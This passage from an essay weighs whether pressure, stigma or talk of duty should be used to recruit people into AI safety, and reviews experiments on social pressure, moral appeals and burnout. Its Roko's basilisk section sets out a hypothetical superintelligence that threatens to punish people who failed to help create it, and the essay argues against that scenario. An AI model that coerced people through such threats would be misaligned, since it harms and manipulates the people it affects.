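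Juvshik may also be too quick to turn to governments. The economist Elinor Ostrom found that fishermen and farmers have often looked after shared waters and pastures under rules that they made and enforced themselves. They did punish cheats, which partly supports Juvshik, but their success shows that the enforcer needn't be the state. It is doubtful that AI companies could do the same. They are few enough to watch one another, but secret training runs are harder to detect than extra fishing boats.

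Another weakness of national rules, as Juvshik acknowledges, is that if the United States regulated its companies, China and Japan could carry on and benefit from American caution. He therefore wants global cooperation and enforcement, and he notes that the Paris Agreement on climate change has no penalties for countries that ignore it. National rules would still reduce the danger from the companies they cover, and a government that restrains its own companies can ask other governments to do the same without hypocrisy.

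A stronger reason to regulate these companies is that they may endanger people. We stop a factory from poisoning a river because people drink the water, not because the factory is free riding on cleaner ones. This reason doesn't apply to people who merely fail to help. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a safety test. Juvshik's free riders are companies and countries, so his argument wouldn't justify fining the nurse, who should at most support the rules.

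### Should people stigmatise AI developers?

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, supports using social pressure to oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2023, he argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* for a non-violent social, cultural, political and economic movement against AGI. He thought violence would almost always damage the movement's cause.

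He has since asked critics to call the people who build such systems evil and to ostracise them. His targets include investors, lobbyists and people who defend the industry on social media. He argues that critics who warn of extinction but stay polite to those responsible will seem not to believe their own warnings, because parents denounce anyone who threatens their children. He also thinks regulation needs moral feeling to support it, because police and soldiers won't enforce rules they don't regard as righteous. He points out that campaigners stigmatised slavery and landmines as well as seeking laws against them.

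Many people who share his fears disagreed with him. Several wanted to condemn the work without condemning the person. An engineer who hears that her project is dangerous can leave it, but if she hears that she is evil, she has less reason to listen and less room to change her mind gradually. Critics also worried that a false accusation is hard to take back once people have acted on it. One critic wanted more accurate judgements rather than gentler ones, and still thought that most staff at the big AI companies were contributing to an atrocity.

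People inside the companies replied too. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected strongly to comparisons with Nazis and said they gave him no wish to engage with the people making them. An Anthropic employee who helps make models more capable said he believed his work reduced the risk overall, though he put the chance that it was a terrible mistake at around 25%. He thought most of his colleagues in the industry were ordinary people or better, and that it took a worse character to work for a tobacco company. Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. But how blameworthy each person is also depends on what she believes and whether she formed that belief carelessly.

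Miller's politics added another difficulty. At a conference of national conservatives, he called for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as traitors to their nation. One reader warned that liberals might start supporting AI if conservatives treated it as a liberal project.

If building superintelligence endangers everyone, everyone has some standing to object, so Miller is right that politeness isn't always a virtue. It is fair to tell someone who works on pretraining, and who accepts that the work might kill us all, that she shouldn't be doing it. Treating everyone connected with the industry alike is much less fair. Miller dismisses safety work at AI companies as public relations, so his campaign would shame researchers who find dangerous flaws as well as executives who ignore them.

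Miller's proposal also presses people to stop what they are doing rather than to contribute. An engineer who resigned and became a gardener would have done what the stigma was meant to achieve without doing any safety research. Miller asks more only of those who want forgiveness, who would have to expose what they had seen and join the campaign against superintelligence. Someone who has never worked in the industry, funded it, lobbied for it or defended it isn't a target. If the campaign drove safety researchers out of AI companies, it might even reduce the number of people who contribute.

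### Roko's basilisk

The most extreme form of pressure that anyone has imagined in this area is a threat from an AI that doesn't exist. In July 2010, Roko Mijic described it in a post on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. People later named it "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

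1. A benevolent superintelligence would save a great many lives, so the sooner it exists, the better.
2. People would work harder to build it if they expected it to punish them for not helping.
3. It can't send a threat back in time, but people can work out today what it would do.
4. So it has a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and didn't help.
5. Anyone who has understood this should therefore help to build it.

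The AI would spare people who had never heard the idea, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. In some versions, it punishes simulated copies of people who have already died. It also rewards the wrong work if the aim is safety, since a researcher who persuaded a company to wait ten years would delay the AI's arrival. According to a later account by Rob Bensinger, Mijic meant the scenario as an argument against building such an AI.

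The fourth step is the weakest. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can change when it was built. A city fines illegal parkers to deter other drivers, but this AI would have no future builders to deter. Punishing people would use up resources and cause suffering without achieving anything.

Mijic's answer drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. On this theory, an agent should choose as if its choice also determined any accurate prediction of that choice. Newcomb's problem shows why that might make sense. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing £1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put £1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Although he has already acted, players who leave the £1,000 behind end up richer. Perhaps an AI could also gain from carrying out a threat after it seems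 too late to matter.

That works only if people today can predict the AI as reliably as the predictor reads the player. Let *G* be the good that people's extra help would do, and *H* the harm of punishing those who don't help. A policy of punishing is worthwhile only if

*G* × (chance they help if it would punish − chance they help if it would not) > *H*

Nobody alive can examine the mind of a future superintelligence, so our guesses about it will be the same whether or not it would punish anyone. The difference in brackets is therefore zero, and the AI gains nothing by punishing people. Yudkowsky likewise objected that a friendly AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment, and that this kind of blackmail requires knowledge of the future agent that humans don't have. People can also decide to ignore such threats, which removes the reason for making them.

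Another problem is that we can imagine any number of future AIs with different demands. One might punish people who failed to build it, and another might punish people who helped to build the first. If the punishments are equally bad, helping makes us safer only if the first AI is more likely than the second, and we have no good reason to think it is. Pascal's argument for believing in God has the same weakness, because some other god might punish those who believe for selfish reasons. A believer in the basilisk could reply that the first AI is very slightly more likely, and that even a tiny difference matters when the punishment is terrible enough. But by that reasoning, any stranger could control us by describing a worse punishment.

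The threat would be wrong even if it worked and people built the AI sooner. A mugger gives you a reason to hand over your wallet, but not a duty to, and you do nothing wrong if you run. Someone who read Mijic's post and went back to her job as a teacher has at worst failed in an imperfect duty to help others, and no such failure could deserve torture. She also can't have wronged the AI by not creating it, because it didn't exist yet.

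We wouldn't call a doctor benevolent if he tortured people who had declined to fund his hospital, however many patients it had saved. The same goes for an AI that hurt a few people to bring cures a month earlier, though a utilitarian might reply that this could be worth it because 170,000 people die every day. A human campaigner who spread the basilisk to recruit AI researchers would also be using a threat she had no right to make, and she would be frightening people with a danger that is almost certainly imaginary.

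Yudkowsky called Mijic an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. He rejected the argument, but he worried that some variant of it might work, and Mijic had mentioned that someone was having nightmares. His reaction led many people to think he believed the threat was real, and deleting the post made it far better known. In 2014, Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", though Gwern, a regular on the forum, said only a few users seemed to take it very seriously.

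Ideas like it may have badly affected a few people. In 2025, The New York Times reported that the blogger Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk and had come to fear being tortured by unfriendly AIs for trying to save the world. Mijic's AI would punish the opposite behavior, and the threat LaSota feared is no more likely, but believing in a threat can hurt people even if it isn't real.

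## Does pressure or talk of duty bring people in?

Campaigners who tell people they have a duty to help with AI safety usually hope to get more people to help. Whether that happens is a factual question, separate from whether the pressure is justified. Researchers have tested social pressure and moral arguments on voters, students and online donors, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on people deciding whether to work in AI safety.

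### Letters to voters

*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on social pressure, which took place before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. The researchers randomly assigned households, with about 344,000 voters in total, to receive one of four letters or none. Every letter urged people to do their civic duty and vote. The first said little else, and the second added that researchers would be checking the public record of who voted. The third listed whether household members had voted in earlier elections, and the fourth listed their neighbours' records too. The last two also promised an updated list after the election.

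| Letter | Turnout | Gain over no letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Duty, and researchers are checking | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Duty, and the household's own record | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Duty, and the neighbours' records | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

The letter that only appealed to duty produced about one extra vote for every 56 people who received it, while the letter that threatened to tell neighbours who had voted produced one for every 12. Schaefer and colleagues cite a figure of 90% for the share of Americans who think voting is a duty, yet fewer than a third of the people who got no letter voted. Some of the non-voters may think the duty covers only general elections, but convincing people that they have a duty clearly doesn't always get them to act on it.

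J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that the effect of the pressure faded over time and that many households who received their neighbours' records phoned to get off the mailing list. A vote is still useful if the voter is annoyed, but an engineer who is annoyed by such pressure may avoid the whole field, or take a job in it and do it badly.

The letters also relied on an official record of something nearly every recipient could do in an hour, and AI safety has no equivalent.

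### Paying to punish free riders

In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested a harsher kind of pressure on 240 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens. Every token put into a shared project returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, the same proportions as in the earlier four-person example. In some rounds, players could then give up one token to take three away from another player. Contributions rose from round to round when players could punish one another and fell when they couldn't. Players punished free riders even though they wouldn't play with them again.

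For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran similar games in 16 places and found that punishment doesn't always help. In some places, players punished high contributors as much as low contributors, which sometimes cancelled out all the gains from punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* names Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens as places where many players punished generous players, and Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich as places where groups soon learned to cooperate. *Human nature the world over not so fast*, a journalist's report, says average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of a player's tokens and describes the punishment of generous players as revenge by people who had been punished themselves.

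Herrmann and colleagues found more of this behaviour in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. They concluded that punishment benefits a group only when people already share strong norms of cooperation. Players in these games knew what cooperation looked like, but people don't agree on what it looks like in AI safety, so someone scolded for not helping may decide that the people who do help are self-righteous.

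Another difference is that resentment can make a year of someone's research less valuable, while a player's token is worth the same however they feel about giving it.

### Do moral arguments make people more generous?

Moral arguments are a gentler way to press people, and psychologists and philosophers have mostly tested them on small gifts to charity. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recalls in the magazine Nautilus that he and two colleagues at first repeatedly failed to write an argument that increased donations, including arguments that giving "is your duty". A moving story about a child whom a charity had rescued did increase them. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May compared such a story with philosophical arguments and a passage from a school physics textbook. The story consistently increased giving, while the arguments had a weaker and less consistent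 effect.

*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), by Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, reports that people promised more to charity after reading a moral argument for giving. The researchers told 1,260 Americans that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to a charity for poor children. They analysed the answers of the 975 people who passed checks on attention and speed. Those who read no appeal promised $35.66 on average. Those who read a version of Singer's drowning-child argument promised $41.83, and those who saw a photograph of a girl in need promised $45.51. The difference between the argument and the photograph was small enough to be due to chance.

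Lindauer and colleagues also asked all participants whether they had a moral responsibility to help such children. People who had read Singer's argument agreed only slightly more than people who had read nothing. So the argument seems to have made them more generous without making them feel much more obliged. But the question came after the donation, when some may have felt they had already done their share.

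Schwitzgebel then collected 90 arguments, mostly from academics. He, Kirstan Brodie and others tested them in two studies, reported in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*. In the first, 2,161 people read either one of five promising arguments or an unrelated text, and those who read an argument gave about $1 more to charity from a possible $10 bonus. In the second, 8,982 people each read one of the 90. Arguments did best when they mentioned children, described exactly what a donation would do, or stressed how much good a small sum could buy.

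Those findings are awkward for AI safety because nobody can say what $5 of safety research buys, whereas a charity can say that $5 buys a mosquito net. Appeals to self-interest didn't help either. Schwitzgebel's earlier analysis, *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity* (2024), reports that people gave $3.22 after reading an argument that appealed to their own interests and $3.49 after reading one that didn't. Those arguments claimed, for example, that giving would make the donor feel good, so we can learn little from them about how people would respond to "AI might kill you too". The 20 features the researchers used to classify the arguments didn't include whether an argument called giving a duty.

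The question isn't settled. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath compared rational, numerical and emotional prompts in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (2025) but still describe the evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive.

### Does the word "obligated" add anything?

Some philosophers, including critics of Singer, worry that demanding too much will put people off morality altogether. Sachs (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Demanding the demanding* and concluded that we shouldn't be at all confident that it has this effect. Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022) tested this directly in *Demanding the Morally Demanding*. They paid 2,500 people £1 each and let them give any of it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. One group read about British parliamentary procedure and another read a moral argument for giving. Three more groups read the same argument and were each told,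 in one extra sentence, either that they could do a lot of good by giving, that they should give, or that they were "morally obligated" to give.

The argument raised the share of people who gave by 11 percentage points and the total they gave by about half. None of the three extra sentences made a clear difference to how many people gave. Grodeck and Schoenegger repeated the main comparison with 1,200 more people, presenting the argument on a charity website, and got a similar result. There was weak evidence in the first experiment that donors who read "morally obligated" gave slightly less, but this didn't recur in the second. So for small gifts, calling help a duty doesn't seem to reduce giving, or to increase it more than calling help an opportunity does. The extra sentence may have been too short to matter after two paragraphs of argument.

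*An Effective Altruist Message Test* compares the two approaches using longer messages. In an online survey of 1,200 Americans, about 200 people read each message. One said that $3,500 could save a life, another gave Singer's pond example, and the third presented giving as an exciting opportunity. None increased the amount people planned to give. Among graduates, the first two raised the share who were at least somewhat interested in effective altruism by more than six percentage points, though the true effect could have been slightly negative or as large as 15 points. The opportunity message did worst overall, and people without a degree seemed to dislike both it and the pond message. Only ten people clicked a link to donate or join.

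It would be rash to conclude that obligation beats opportunity. One reader pointed out that being able to save a life for $3,500 is itself an opportunity, and that the "opportunity" message was more about being a great person.

The type of duty may also matter. *Testing the Motivational Strength of Positive and Negative Duty Arguments* compares Singer's argument that we must help poor people with Thomas Pogge's argument that we must stop harming them through unjust global institutions. Both arguments had modest effects, and Pogge's increased donations in a repeat of the second study. This is some reason to expect that telling AI developers about the risks they create would move them more than a general appeal to help. But developers, unlike online donors, could lose their jobs by agreeing.

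### From a small gift to a career

Voting takes an hour, and a donor in these experiments gives away part of a small windfall, but someone who joins a safety institute has to still want to be there three years later. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's analysis, a teacher says several of his students began giving after reading Singer, but those he followed up with had stopped once the term ended. This is only an anecdote, but none of the donor experiments checked whether people were still giving a year later.

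Pressure could bring in many more people and still leave the field worse off if they left sooner. Suppose 100 people would join without pressure and stay for five years each, providing 500 years of work. If pressure raised recruitment by the same proportion as the neighbours' letter raised voting, 127 people would join. If they stayed for only three years on average, they would provide 381 years of work, and senior researchers would have to train 27 more beginners. These lengths of stay are invented. To match the 500 years, the 127 recruits would have to stay for nearly four years each.

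### Why do people stay or leave?

The closest evidence on why people stay comes from effective altruism, a movement that many AI safety researchers belong to. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) spoke to about 20 people who knew a lot about who stays and who leaves. Twelve said people stay for their friends and community, seven mentioned career benefits, and six mentioned moral motivation. The main reasons for leaving were having no way to contribute, not fitting in or falling out with others, moving house or having a child, and burnout.

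West's interviewees were mostly organisers of local groups describing other people. An organiser can easily see that someone has moved to another city, but may never learn that the person was tired of feeling guilty. West also didn't set out to interview people who had left.

In a 2026 survey, the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg's team questioned people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of these, 68% reported trouble switching off after work, 59% said they had experienced burnout and 56% reported guilt. About half said such problems hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have clinical anxiety or depression. Greenberg discusses the survey with the host, Rodriguez, in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June.

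Those are high figures, but the survey can't show that talk of duty caused them. People prone to guilt may be drawn to work presented as saving the world. People with problems may have been more likely to answer, while those who had burned out and left were unlikely to hear about the survey. Other research careers are hard too. In a 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people in AI safety are also on short contracts and competing for the next one, which would be stressful in any field.

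### What it feels like from inside

Personal accounts better show how moral pressure might wear people down. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that because the need is practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Rodriguez says on the 80,000 Hours episode that she finds it hard to believe she shouldn't feel guilty for not doing more. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that some of their clients work frantically, neglect themselves and then collapse. Greenberg accepts that being harsh on yourself often gets results, which is why people are afraid to stop, but he thinks it is hard to sustain.

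*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is a first-hand account of summer 2026 at Constellation, an office shared by people from many safety organisations. One resident arrived fairly sure they would change their life to work in the field, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Workload didn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people also talked about AI over lunch, at home and at parties, which left nowhere to get away from it. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be common even among people who don't work especially long hours, because it is hard to justify stopping when you think your work might prevent extinction.

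Nobody in these stories describes a campaigner threatening or shaming them. Most of the pressure seems to come from their own beliefs and from being surrounded by people who share them. If so, recruiters might not reduce it much by saying "opportunity" instead of "duty". But the people in these stories were in unusually intense surroundings, and someone who works from Leeds and whose family never mentions AI may feel quite differently.

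### Does pressure recruit the wrong people?

People's reasons for joining may matter a lot in research, even though they make little difference in an election. Pressure works best on people who care what others think of them, and a research field needs some people who don't, because they help to find its mistakes. Pressure could also leave the field worse off if an appeal to guilt attracted 30 more beginners but put off three of the scarce senior researchers who could have supervised them, and the organisers would still report a successful campaign.

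There is stronger evidence that groups can silence disagreement even without moral pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, students judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same plainly wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often if even one actor gave the right answer. Judging which research will make superintelligence safe is far harder than judging the length of a line, so a newcomer has more reason to think everyone else knows better.

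She may also be wrong about what everyone else thinks. In 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want. According to its *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, the researchers greatly overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence and underestimated how much they valued hard work and collaboration. If researchers can misjudge their colleagues' values, each of them could also privately doubt a popular project while assuming that nobody else does. A colleague described in the account from Constellation had picked up so many gestures and speech patterns from people in the field that someone could tell who had influenced him. This kind of copying is harmless, but it might do harm if it extends to people's views about which problems are important.

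Talk of duty could make this worse. If a researcher says her team's project is pointless, colleagues who think everyone must help may hear an excuse for doing less. But a sense of duty can also make people speak up, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. The effect probably depends on whether people feel a duty to reduce the danger or to be loyal to those who say they are reducing it. No study has measured either effect in AI safety, so claims that pressure has damaged the field's research are guesses.

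### An experiment that would help

A fellowship programme could test some of this fairly cheaply by emailing machine learning students about its next round and randomly assigning each student one of three messages. All three would give the same facts about AI risk and the same link. The first would add nothing else, the second would add that the fellowship is an exceptional chance to do good, and the third would add that people with machine learning skills have a duty to help.

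If 2% of students normally apply, the programme would need about 3,800 students per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. That is feasible, but it would produce only 76 to 114 applicants per message. A programme that accepts 3% of them would have two to four fellows from each group, far too few to compare the groups on who stays in the field or does good work.

So several programmes would also have to vary what they tell people after accepting them. If 80% of fellows normally go on to work in the field, as at MATS, researchers would need about 290 fellows per message to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 70%. That is 870 fellows for three messages, or more than a third of the technical fellows expected to finish in 2026. Mentors would have to keep to their assigned message throughout the fellowship, because one email is unlikely to change what someone does two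 years later.

The researchers should measure more than whether people stay. They could ask fellows about guilt and sleep, and have outside experts rate the fellows' work without knowing which message each fellow had received. To test whether fellows will disagree with authority, the researchers could give each one a seriously flawed research plan from a respected director and see who points out the flaw.

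They should also interview some of the students who never applied. If an appeal brought in ten good applicants but convinced a hundred other students that AI safety is a cult, counting only applications would make it look like a success.
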